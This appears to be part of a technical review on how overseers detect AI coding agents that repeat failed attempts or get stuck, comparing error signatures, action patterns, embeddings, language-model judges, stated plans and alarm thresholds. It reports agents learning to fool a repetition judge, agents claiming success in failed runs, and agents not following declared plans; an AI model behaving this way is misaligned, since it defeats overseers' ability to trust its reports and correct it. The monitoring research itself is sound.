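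Some failures produce no error at first. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent then built a website in the wrong place and saw no error until step 23. Across all failed runs, the median decisive mistake came at step 7, and the first visible sign of failure came around step 16. An overseer who compares only error messages can't detect repetition during that gap.

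### Richer signatures

An overseer could keep more than one cleaned line of output. The next table compares several options on the six attempts:

| What the signature keeps | Attempts matched with attempt 1 | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error line without numbers | 2, 3, 4, 6 | Ignores values that vary by chance | Merges different wrong results |
| First error line with numbers | 2, 3, 4, 6 | Detects when an edit changes a wrong result | Splits failures over times, addresses and other changing values |
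| Error type and stack trace | 2, 3, 4, 6 | Identifies which check failed | Splits failures when the agent renames or wraps functions |
| Command and first error line | 2, 3, 4, 6 | Separates commands that share a vague message | Splits failures when the agent words a command differently |
| Full set of failing tests | 2, 3, 4 | Detects partial repairs | Splits failures when a flaky test changes its result |

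Numbers matter most when they are the result the test checks. If an edit changed the parser test's message from "2 != 3" to "0 != 3", the agent would learn that the edit affected the record count. A signature without numbers would hide this, because both messages would become "AssertionError: # != #". SAP HANA's developers told An and colleagues that messages such as this were too generic to help them find a cause.

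Keeping every number would bring back the false splits that An and colleagues removed. A compromise would be to run the tests twice before the agent makes any edits and remove only the values that differ between runs. This would keep "2 != 3" and discard a changing time or address, but it would take extra testing time and could miss values that change only occasionally.

Another option is to exclude vague messages from matching. An and colleagues tried requiring a minimum number of different words in a message, which raised precision but lowered recall. A minimum of two would exclude the parser test's message, because "AssertionError" is its only word. The overseer would no longer merge attempts 4 and 6 with attempt 1, but would also miss the repeats in attempts 2 and 3.

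Stack traces can help when a test contains several assertions (checks). An agent that gets past the first assertion and fails at the second may have made progress, even if both print the same message. Alshammari and colleagues measured how often failures caused by real defects matched earlier failures from flaky tests. For AssertionError, 67% of the real failures matched when the researchers compared only the error type, and 22% matched when they added the stack trace. The trace made no difference for UnknownHostException, the error raised when a program can't find a computer on the network, because that name was specific enough by itself in the projects they tested.

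*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses a detector that can require a repeat of both the command and its failure. The harness then sends the agent a message stating that the same attempt produced the same result and requesting a different action. This doesn't help in the parser example, because the agent uses one test command throughout.

Comparing the full set of failing tests distinguishes attempt 6 from attempt 1, because one test now passes. A shrinking set often means progress, although an agent can also shrink it by deleting a test. Flaky tests make the comparison less reliable. If five tests each fail 10% of the time at random, two runs of the same code have only a 37% chance of producing the same set of failures. An overseer could leave known flaky tests out of the comparison, but would then miss real changes in their results.

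All five signatures match attempt 4 with attempt 1 as well as attempt 3, because attempts 3 and 4 produce identical output.

None of the signatures matches attempt 5 with attempt 1, because the ImportError hides the old failure. The overseer could recognize that the error comes from code the agent has just written and treat the attempt as untested. But it would have to compare the edits rather than the errors to find out that the wrapper contains the same guard as before.

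## Matching attempts by the approach taken

Comparing edits instead of errors can still miss a repeated approach, because an agent can write the same idea as many different pieces of code. Attempt 3 uses new names and attempt 5 adds a new function, but both guard against a parser error, as attempt 1 did. Of attempts 3, 4 and 5, only attempt 4 uses a new idea.

To match attempts that are worded differently, an overseer could compare the pattern of the agent's actions, the embeddings of its edits, or the outputs of the edited programs. It could also ask a language model whether the attempts use the same idea. The next table lists predictions of how each method would handle the example.

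| What the overseer compares | Attempt 3 with 1 (same idea) | Attempt 4 with 1 (new idea) | Attempt 5 with 1 (same idea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of actions | Match | Match: a false merge | Match |
| Embeddings of the edits | Probably a match | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Outputs of the edited programs | Depends on the inputs | Depends on the inputs | No match: a false split |
| A language model's judgment | Probably a match | Probably no match | Probably a match |

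### The pattern of actions

Agents can word commands that do the same job in many ways. Shu and colleagues therefore translate each event in a log into one of a fixed set of standard actions before looking for patterns. Renaming a variable or rewording a search doesn't affect the resulting sequence of actions.

An agent may try a new idea without changing its sequence of actions. If the agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests in every attempt, then attempts 1, 3, 4 and 5 all have the sequence "read, edit, test". Most successful debugging has this sequence too. Adding the name of the edited file to each action would separate attempt 4 from attempt 1, but it would also separate attempt 3 from attempt 1 if the calling function is in a different file.

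George and colleagues measured how well such patterns reveal wasted work. They built a stock-market assistant and recorded 1,575 runs, using 525 requests and three sets of instructions. They labeled 57 runs as bad cycles, in which the agent either hit a limit on repeated calls or kept regenerating information it already had. They then tried four detectors:

- The call-count detector flags a run if one part of the system calls another unusually often.
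- The sequence detector flags a run if a series of at least three steps recurs unusually often.
- The output detector flags a run if two related steps return text with very similar embeddings.
- The combined detector looks for recurring sequences first, then checks whether the outputs are similar.

For the sequence detector, "unusually often" means that

w > μ + kσ

where w is the number of times the sequence occurs, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these counts for all sequences in the run, and k is a setting.

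| Detector | Precision | Recall | Bad cycles found, of 57 | Other runs flagged, of 1,518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call counts | 5% | 44% | 25 | 525 |
| Sequences | 30% | 88% | 50 | about 115 |
| Outputs | 16% | 91% | 52 | 267 |
| Combined | 62% | 86% | 49 | about 30 |

The combined detector classified 98% of runs correctly, only two percentage points more than a program that never flagged anything would have. However, requiring both kinds of evidence removed most of the false alarms. Many of the output detector's false alarms came from similar-looking lists of share prices.

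These results probably overstate how well the detectors would do on new runs. George and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the best results on the same 1,575 runs. They were also detecting silent cycles, in which the agent gets identical outputs. Those are easier to detect than an altered repeat like attempts 1 and 5, which differ in both their code and their errors.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, rebuilt the detectors and tested how well each separated 596 failed runs from 64 successful ones. In these runs, an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. The AUC was 0.57 for repeated actions, 0.66 for similar text and 0.67 for the two combined, compared with 0.72 for just counting the steps in a run.

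This is compatible with the earlier results, because the two studies measured different things. In most of the failed customer-service runs, the agent gave up early, often by handing the customer to a person. Only 27% of failed runs contained any repeated action that the detector counts, compared with 14% of successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif also compared text by rarity-weighted words instead of embeddings. Their result is a reason not to use a repetition detector as a general alarm for failure, but it is weak evidence of how well the detector finds repetition.

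Matching action patterns works best on the simplest loops. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 coding tasks and tested a rule that flags any series of three commands that recurs at least three times. The rule caught all five tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro never submitted a patch, with no false alarms for Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5. On one of those tasks, Gemini spent all 250 steps of every run repeating the same search and print commands without editing anything. An agent that keeps rewriting its code would seldom trigger this rule, because each edit is a different command.

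### Embeddings and the pull of names

Embeddings help to match stack traces, and in principle they could also match two edits that express the same idea in different words. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) tested whether embeddings recognize a procedure when its details change. They used records of 336 agent runs in a text simulation of a home. Each task belongs to one of six types, such as heating an object and then putting it somewhere.

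For each of 118 instructions, a program ranked the 336 runs by how similar their embeddings were to the instruction's. Given an instruction to heat an egg, for example, the program should rank a run of another heating task first. The table gives the share of instructions for which the top-ranked run was a correct match, under three definitions of "correct".

| A right match must have | Random choice | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
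|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same type of task | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| The same type and a different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| The same type, a different object and a different place to put it | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

When the correct match involved a different object, the two stronger embedding models did about as well as chance. When it also involved a different place, all three models did worse than chance. Rashid and Kellis conclude that the embeddings depend more on the literal words in a record than on the structure of the task.

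The drop is less severe than it looks because the stricter definitions count a run as wrong if it has the right type of task but the same object. The Qwen model's score fell from 75.4% to 17.8%, so the top result was this kind of run in about 58% of searches. The model often found the right procedure, but it ranked examples higher when they also named the same object.

This preference could mislead an agent's overseer in two ways. All the attempts in a run mention the same files, functions and tests, which makes attempts 1 and 4 look alike even if their ideas differ. Attempt 3 changes the names around the guard, removing some of the words that would link it to attempt 1. The household study can't show how often either mistake would occur, because it matched whole tasks rather than failed attempts at one task. It also compared a one-line instruction with a full record, while an overseer would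 compare two edits of similar length.

In a closer test, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem used the same approach. The researchers defined approaches as different if the solutions used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. They then compared people's judgments with two automatic measures, one based on embeddings and one on shared pairs of words.

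Both measures sometimes put two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. One reason was shared material, such as the problem statement and the answer format. At the median problem, the correct solutions had 61% of their words in common, and both measures did worse on problems where the overlap was higher. The other reason was rewording, where changes as small as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 were enough to cause the error.

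An overseer can remove much of the shared material by embedding only the lines the agent changed. This would probably match attempt 3 with attempt 1, since the guard makes up most of both edits. Attempt 5 is harder to match because its wrapper and import add lines that attempt 1 doesn't have.

The choice of comparison also affects what a high score means. On some of Mehta's tasks, a model submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed. The embeddings of those patches had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.91, depending on the model, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for patches from different tasks. Mehta concludes that the models kept writing the same wrong fix. This is clearly right in at least one case, where the astronomy library Astropy needed a conversion removed, but Claude understood the task as keeping the conversion and adding a warning about it.

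However, two patches for one task usually change the same files and use the same names, so they would resemble each other more than unrelated patches even if their ideas differed. Mehta also found that the patches were more alike than those from failed tasks on which a model submitted only some of the time. This comparison is better, but it still doesn't reveal the idea behind each patch. An overseer would need to know how similar two attempts at the same task are when people agree their approaches differ.

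### Running both edits on the same inputs

Programs that look different may still do the same thing, and an overseer can check this by running them. The 2025 paper *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* uses this to choose among programs a language model has written for one task. Its method runs every program on the same inputs and groups those whose outputs are all identical. If the largest group contains a large enough share of the programs, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise it gives no answer.

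Martinez, Kechagia and colleagues (2022), in *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment*, group patches in a similar way:

1. They apply each patch to the faulty program and use standard tools to generate tests from the patched version.
2. They run each new test several times and discard any whose result changes.
3. They run the remaining tests on every patched version, including versions that other patches produced.
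4. They group two patches if both fail the same tests with the same messages.

The evaluation covered 1,910 patches from 25 repair tools. All of them passed the projects' own tests, although 1,231 were wrong. Among bugs with at least two different patches, the new tests revealed a difference in behavior for almost half. Reviewing one patch from each group would reduce the number a developer has to read by a median of 50%.

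An agent's failed attempts are a less favorable case. Suppose the overseer tries the edits from the parser example on three files. Assume the parser raises an error on malformed lines, the failing test contains no such lines, and attempt 4 made the tokenizer look for a character that never appears in these files. The guard in attempt 1 skips a malformed line, while the guard in attempt 3 skips the whole file.

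| Input file | No edit | Attempt 1 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good lines, with a final newline | 3 records | 3 records | 3 records | 3 records | ImportError |
| Three good lines, no final newline | 2 records | 2 records | 2 records | 2 records | ImportError |
| Bad second line, with a final newline | Error | 2 records | 0 records | Error | ImportError |

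On the first two files, attempts 1, 3 and 4 behave identically, so the overseer would wrongly merge attempt 4 with the others. The third file separates attempt 4, but it also separates attempt 1 from attempt 3, even though they share an idea. No selection of these files produces the right grouping. Attempt 5 ends up in its own group unless the overseer repairs its import first.

Different approaches can produce the same output, because an output depends on what an edit does, while an approach is the agent's reason for making it. Neither the guard nor the wrong tokenizer change affects the failing test, and any two edits with no effect produce equal outputs. But the agent has learned different things from these two, and only one of the ideas is still worth pursuing.

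Similar approaches can also produce different outputs. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two seemingly interchangeable patches for the web framework Django, both meant to print the last two digits of a year. One writes the year with four digits and keeps the last two, while the other divides by 100 and keeps the remainder. The first crashes because it mistakenly calls Django's own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number. The second works. An overseer who compared outputs would count these as different approaches, even though the first needs only a small correction to work.

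Ugare and Chandra call two patches "equivalent modulo tests" if every test gives the same pass or fail result for both. Attempts 1, 3 and 4 are equivalent by this definition because they pass and fail the same tests. Ugare and Chandra asked a language model to predict equivalence by reading the code without running it. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, it was right 78% of the time with ordinary instructions. Accuracy rose to 89% when the model had to state what each patch changed and trace its effect on each test. On an easier set of 200 patches, the best result was 93%, compared with 73% for a simple measure of text similarity. These figures are for predicting test results, which a model could do perfectly without being able to recognize a repeated idea.

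Running more tests reveals more differences between patches, but it doesn't show which differences matter. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated new tests to compare agents' patches with the developers' fixes. A later audit, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), reports that in that study, 260 of the 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one new test. People examined 77 of those and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. Matching test results are also inconclusive because, as *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) points out, nearly identical programs may differ on a single boundary case that no test covers.

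Comparing outputs is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether an edit changed the program's behavior on the failing input. In the example, the edits in attempts 1, 3 and 4 did not, and telling the agent so might lead it to find the wrong character in attempt 4.

### Asking a language model

A language model can consider the agent's stated reasons for two edits as well as the code. Lee and colleagues measured how well a model compares solutions to their mathematics problems. Two people labeled the same 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 64, and the researchers settled the other 16. A judge based on GPT-5.2 agreed with the final labels on 85% of pairs.

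The judge got 2 of the 64 clear pairs wrong but disagreed with the researchers on 10 of the 16 disputed ones. A judge like this is reliable when the answer is obvious to people, but not when a pair is borderline. An overseer could ask two people, or two models, and treat disagreement as a sign that the pair is borderline.

Results also depend on the definition of an approach. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) tells a judge to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are "completely distinct" and to ignore differences in smaller steps. Lee and colleagues' definition separates solutions that differ meaningfully in even one respect. A judge following the instructions in *Rewarding the Rare* would probably treat attempts 4 and 6 as the same, so an overseer who blocked repeats on that basis would have blocked the agent's best attempt.

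One remedy is for the overseer to ask separately what the agent assumed was wrong in each attempt and what kind of change it made. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of research proposals, divides each idea into a problem, a motivation, an approach and a plan, and has a judge match each part. In one example, two proposals address the time it takes to load parts of a large model. One retrains the model to reuse parts that are already loaded, and the other leaves the model alone and predicts which parts it will need. A judge that asked only about the problem would have merged them. In the parser case, the agent assumed a parser error and added a guard in attempts 1, 3 and 5, while attempt 4 differs on both counts.

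Rashid and Kellis gave language models a related task. For each household instruction, a model saw the ten runs with the most similar embeddings and picked the one that followed the same procedure with a different object. The researchers measured how much of the recoverable gap this closed:

share closed = (right first after − right first before) ÷ (right in top ten − right first before)

Three models closed between 43% and 76% of the gap between how often the right match came first and how often it was in the top ten, depending on the model and the embeddings. For example, if those figures were 15% and 65%, a model that raised the first to 40% would close half the gap. Most of the models' remaining errors, 72% to 88%, were runs with the right procedure but the same object.

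This suggests that a language model can often match attempts correctly even when names mislead an embedding. It doesn't show that a model can detect when an attempt is new, because the instructions stated that exactly one of the ten candidates matched, whereas an overseer's judge must be able to answer "none of these". The model that closed the most of the gap on household tasks was usually among the weakest on a similar test in mathematics, so success in one field is poor evidence of success in another.

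### Judges that look for loops

Some systems check more broadly whether the agent is stuck. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a team of agents that work on websites, files and code, directed by an agent called the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator keeps a "progress ledger" and answers five questions before each new instruction, including whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress. A counter rises each time the team is looping or not making progress. When the counter passes 2, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, revises the plan and clears the agents' working memory.

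Suppose the Orchestrator answered these questions once after each of the six attempts, and nothing lowered the counter. If it recognized attempts 2, 3 and 5 as repeats, it would revise the plan after attempt 5. If it also took the unchanged message in attempt 4 as a lack of progress, it would revise the plan after attempt 4, when the agent had just looked at the tokenizer for the first time. Either outcome is possible because the questions don't define "repeating itself".

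Studies of how well judges agree with people on such matters usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, a language model and people agreed on whether a step made progress toward a subgoal with a κ of 0.87. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports a κ of 0.73 for judgments of how efficiently an agent carried out its task.

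Agreement can also be much lower. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model and a person labeled what an agent was doing at each of 56 steps. Their κ was 0.22 on whether a step involved planning and 0.14 on whether it involved reasoning. The sample is tiny and had only one human judge, but the lower agreement is plausible because "planning" is open to interpretation, while people and models can check progress toward a stated subgoal against what happened on the screen. None of these figures measures agreement on whether two failed attempts share an idea, which seems closer to labeling planning than to checking progress.

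Clear written rules help only if they describe the right thing. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a 2026 study of models that diagnose faults in cloud services, defines repetition for its annotators, with examples and a severity scale. Under its rules, annotators look for heavily overlapping wording or repeated planning text in consecutive replies. A judge who followed these rules would catch an agent that keeps restating its plan, but would probably miss one that describes the same guard in new words.

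A judge also needs to see the evidence that settles the question. Naagarajan and Streif showed a language model the full transcripts of their customer-service runs and asked whether each run had failed. It answered yes for 99% of them. Even scoring the runs by the probability behind each answer gave an AUC of only 0.43, which is no better than guessing. Success depended on the final contents of a database that the model couldn't inspect. TokenEconomizer's judge similarly lacks some of the evidence it needs to judge approaches, because it sees which files the agent edited but not the edits themselves.

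Using a judge's answers to train an agent also risks teaching the agent to fool the judge. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for producing solutions that a judge considered different, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of finding new approaches. An agent trained to avoid being flagged by a repetition judge might likewise learn to make old ideas look new, and the overseer would then see fewer repeats even though the agent was still repeating itself.

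### Whether stated plans help

Asking an agent to state its approach might be the simplest way to learn it. Before attempt 5, the agent might write "I'll try a more robust wrapper", which sounds new, or "I'll guard the parser again", which reveals the repetition. Either statement is useful only if the agent then does what it described.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then work through the task one step at a time. The plan was in the agents' input, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. On SWE-Bench tasks, only 12% to 25% of runs passed this check, depending on the model. The pass rate was higher for the shortest plans, at 33% to 48%, and for one set of web tasks, at 42% to 68%.

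These figures may understate how faithful agents are. An agent that plans to reproduce a bug, add a guard to the parser and run the tests would fail the check if it skipped the first step, even though its stated approach was accurate. The check is also hard to apply. When two people judged 100 household runs in the same study, the κ between them was only 0.35, and the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The results are a good reason not to rely on a long plan as a record of what happened, but a much weaker reason to distrust an agent's one-sentence diagnosis of the problem.

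An overseer can't assume that an agent is following a plan that someone else gave it. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) studied 21,120 coding runs, most of them with instructions to follow a set plan. Periodic reminders reduced departures from the plan, and without a plan the agents fell back on habits from training. Magentic-One's designers describe their plan as a hint that agents don't have to follow exactly.

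Asking an agent for a short statement of its approach seems to have little effect on its success rate or the length of its run. Mehta had two models explain their understanding of the bug and their strategy before making a first edit. Claude's share of tasks solved went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%, and the average run length changed by three steps or fewer. The statements didn't improve the fixes, but an overseer could still collect them for comparison. Wei's agents produced the same kind of record by declaring each new hypothesis as they worked.

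The overseer should then check each statement against the edit that follows. If the agent says it will fix the tokenizer but adds another guard, the edit is better evidence of what it tried. If the edit is ambiguous, as when an agent rewrites a whole function, the statement may be the only clue to the edit's purpose. A judge that sees both the statement and the edit can also recognize attempt 5 as a repeat before the agent runs the test.

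## Deciding when repetition justifies stepping in

An overseer who recognizes attempt 5 as a repeat still has to decide whether to intervene. The agent might drop the approach on its own, and interrupting it could do more harm than one wasted attempt. The decision depends on how likely it is that the agent is stuck, and on how much harm would come from interrupting it needlessly or leaving it stuck.

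### Repeating an attempt and being stuck

An agent is stuck if, left alone, it will use up the rest of its budget without getting closer to a solution. Repetition is about what the agent has already done, while being stuck is about what it will do next, so either can occur without the other:

| | Not stuck | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an approach | Attempt 3 adds a second guard, but attempt 4 turns to the tokenizer | An agent reopens the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps until it runs out of steps |
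| Doesn't repeat | Attempt 6 improves on attempt 4 | An agent moves from one wrong approach to another |

The examples on the right come from desktop runs that Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) reviewed by hand in *CURA*. Of the 71 failed runs, six reached the limit of 100 steps. Four of those six were loops, but in the other two the agent was still making varied progress when it ran out of steps.

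Some agents get stuck because of an obstacle they can't remove, such as a missing access token. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), an agent in this situation should check for a way to recover and report that it needs outside help.

An overseer may not be able to tell from the record of a run whether the agent is stuck. Jain and Vedam (2026) prove this in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* with two imaginary agents, each of which has failed so far and has one call left. The first always succeeds on its next call. The second either succeeds on its first call or never does. The overseer should let the first agent continue and restart the second, but has seen the same thing in both cases. Studying the record more closely can't help, so the overseer needs to know how runs of this kind usually go.

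### Measures of progress

A repeat is less worrying if the agent is otherwise making progress. The next table applies three measures of progress to the six attempts.

| Attempt | Fewer failing tests | Changed files | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guard around the parse call | No | Yes | Largely: a parser error |
| 2. Rerun with no edit | No | No | No |
| 3. Guard in the calling function | No | Yes | No |
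| 4. Wrong change to the tokenizer | No | Yes | Yes: one version of the repair |
| 5. Guard through a new wrapper | No | Yes | No |
| 6. Tokenizer repair for one line-ending style | Yes | Yes | Yes: that the tokenizer is sound |

Counting failing tests is the most direct measure of progress. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) treats a program as moving in the right direction if fewer tests fail than at the start of the task. It separately tracks whether an edit has broken something, since an agent that fixes three tests and breaks two still lowers the count. The count misses what the agent learned from attempts 1 and 4, because neither made any test pass.

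A passing test can also be misleading. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first test that agents passed in 893 coding runs. Even when an agent had run the file or module containing the benchmark's hidden tests, 28% of the patches failed those tests. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 20.9% of successful repairs to a single requirement left another stated requirement unmet. Agents can also write a correct fix and then lose it through later edits, according to a finding cited in *Termination Lag* (2026).

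Changes to files mostly show that the agent is active. If we judged progress by file changes, every attempt except the second would count, including both useless guards. But an agent that spent an hour reading code and found the defect would appear to have done nothing.

Ruling out explanations is closest to what debugging requires, but the overseer has to infer whether the agent has done so, and the agent can rule out the wrong one. After attempt 4, an agent might conclude that the tokenizer is sound and look elsewhere. It would seem to have eliminated an explanation even though the tokenizer was the cause. An agent can also rule out one unlikely explanation after another without ever reaching the answer, so a run can get stuck without repeating anything.

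### The cost of each mistake

Let s be the probability that the agent is stuck, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed loop. Stepping in costs (1 − s) × F on average, because it is a mistake only if the agent isn't stuck. Waiting costs s × M. The overseer should therefore step in when

s > F ÷ (F + M)

M is the amount that stepping in would have saved, which depends on how well the response works. Suppose a stuck agent will waste another $9, and a warning frees half the stuck agents that receive one. All the costs here are invented.

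| | Gentle warning | Forced stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm, F | $0.50 for some unnecessary checking | $36 for losing a result the user needed |
| Cost of a missed loop, M | $4.50, half of $9 | $9 |
| Step in if the chance of being stuck exceeds | 10% | 80% |

In the 60 coding runs that Li and colleagues studied, 20% of those with a repeated error signature failed. The chance that such an agent is stuck can't be higher than its chance of failing, so given these trade-offs, a repeated error might justify a warning but is far from enough to justify a stop.

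The weak point of the example is the $0.50. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured what interventions do to agents that would have succeeded. They use a version of the rule that counts only successes and failures:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening helps if p > d ÷ (r + d), where p is the share of runs that fail without help, r is the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. This rule is for deciding whether to turn on an intervention system rather than for judging a single alarm.

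In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued about 12% of the failures and turned about 56% of the successes into failures, so at those rates it helps only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time. Qwen-3-8B was above that threshold, and in the full test warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. On a set of research questions, however, warnings lowered MiniMax-M2.1's accuracy from 64% to between 35% and 37%. The model that triggered the warnings predicted failure well, with an AUC of 0.94 across the agents tested, so poor prediction doesn't explain the drop.

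Warnings about repetition may be safer than these results suggest. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed, and an overseer can't detect a repeat until the agent has tried something. Vasudev and colleagues still recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention before relying on it.

### How false alarms add up

The threshold applies to a single decision, but an overseer may check an agent after every call. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

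Checks on the same run are rarely independent. If a rule is applied to the last 20 calls after each new call, consecutive checks share 19 calls and will probably produce the same result.

| Relationship between the 100 checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| Independent | 63% |
| Ten groups of ten, with every check in a group agreeing | 10% |
| All agree | 1% |

Every row has an average of one false alarm per run. When checks are correlated, false alarms come in bursts, so more runs have none.

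A second check is less useful for confirming the first when their errors are correlated. Two independent detectors that each give a false alarm 1% of the time will both do so in only one of 10,000 cases, but if they always agree, the second adds nothing. In *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, a fixed rule flags a possible loop and a language model then assesses whether the agent is stuck. The rule's evidence is kept out of the model's instructions so that it won't bias the answer. But both checks still examine the same run, and could both mistake useful scrolling for a loop.

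An overseer can avoid estimating the correlation by setting an error rate for the whole run. One way is to find the highest alarm score in each successful run, then choose a threshold that only 5% of those runs exceed. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a statistical test that the overseer can repeat at every step while still controlling the false-alarm rate for the run.

Kumar and colleagues tried a similar test, which works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at each step that the run will look unlike a successful one. If the run behaves like a successful one, the bets are fair or slightly unfavorable, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%, however many bets the gambler makes. An alarm set to go off at $10 flagged 9.7% of the successful runs.

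Adding up evidence across steps also makes an alarm less sensitive to one odd step. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a paper on predicting loops in models' written reasoning, compared a running total with a simpler trigger. The simpler trigger caught slightly more loops, but its false-alarm rate often exceeded 50%.

### CURA's running total

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, uses a running total for its main alarm. They tested it on 361 desktop tasks, of which their agent solved 290 and failed 71. CURA can't see inside the model and makes no language model calls of its own. At each step, it does the following:

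1. It measures six signals. These are how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "going in circles", how much text it produced, how unusual the step was in its timing and other measurements, how surprising the next screen was, how new that screen was, and how the agent's visits are spread over different screens.
2. It compares each signal with its normal value and adds the differences to get a score for the step, Sₜ. A higher score means more risk.
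3. It updates the running total, Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).
4. It raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose each step adds its score minus 0.5 to a running total that can't fall below 0. If the scores for five steps are 0.2, 1.5, 2.0, −1.0 and 3.0, the totals are 0, 1.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 3.5, so a threshold of 3 would trigger an alarm at the fifth step. Subtracting 0.5 each time lets the total fall during ordinary work, and the floor of 0 keeps a long quiet start from offsetting high scores later.

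Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs. They start with a high threshold and lower it in stages, testing each time whether the data rule out a false-alarm rate above a chosen limit. They keep the last threshold that passes. A successful run counts as a false alarm if its total ever crosses the threshold, so the false-alarm rate already accounts for checking the total repeatedly during a run. The method gives 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, provided future runs resemble the calibration runs.

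| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Flagged runs that failed | Median steps left after the alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 74% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 61% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 48% | 19 |

The fourth column is calculated from the run counts. At the 10% limit, for example, CURA flagged 30 failed runs and 19 successful ones. None of the three settings reaches the 80% that the invented costs require for a forced stop, but all three easily justify a warning.

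The rates in the table come from the same successful runs that set the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues repeatedly held some runs back for testing, the 10% setting did almost as well, flagging 41% of failures and 5.6% of successes. But the threshold doesn't transfer well to other agents. The false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model did the planning.

Much of this performance comes from failing runs being long. Over complete runs, the total number of tokens the agent produced separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.802. The best combination of signals reached 0.828, but chance could explain the difference. CURA's advantage is clearer during a run. At the 20% limit, it caught 56% of failures in held-out tests, compared with 38% for an alarm based on tokens alone. But at the 5% limit, the token alarm was slightly ahead, with 27% against 24%.

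The overseer can't wait for the agent to report failure before stepping in. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, and none ended with it reporting failure. Claims of success also became less reliable as runs got longer, with 88% correct within the first ten steps but only 41% after fifty steps. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that in customer-service tests, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures in some domains, but in only 3% in telecom support.

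CURA works best on prolonged failures. It caught 61% of those in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none of the five in the media player and document editor. It has little to measure when an agent quickly does the wrong thing and stops.

### Trying a rule for repeated actions

Kumar and colleagues also tested a rule that looks only for repetition. It flags a run if three conditions hold:

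- The same series of three actions occurs at least three times.
- The repetition spans more than 40 steps.
- At most 8 of the last 20 actions are new.

The rule agreed with manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged agents doing legitimately repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated among different wrong approaches, because they never repeated a series of actions. Fifteen runs are too few for a reliable error rate, but a stricter or looser setting would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a loop detector also needs a measure of progress, such as a completed milestone or a change to a file.

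Repetition was a better warning sign in a weaker agent. When a model with 7 billion parameters attempted the same tasks, revisiting old screens and repeating actions were among the best predictors of failure. For the stronger agent, the amount of text it produced was a better predictor than repetition.

### What the overseer can do

Detecting a problem achieves little unless the response works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In a third of them, some part of the system detected the fault, but detection never led to a response that removed the resulting bad state.

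The next table compares several responses by the share of tasks solved. The coding results come from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the map game results from *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), and the desktop results from Kumar and colleagues.

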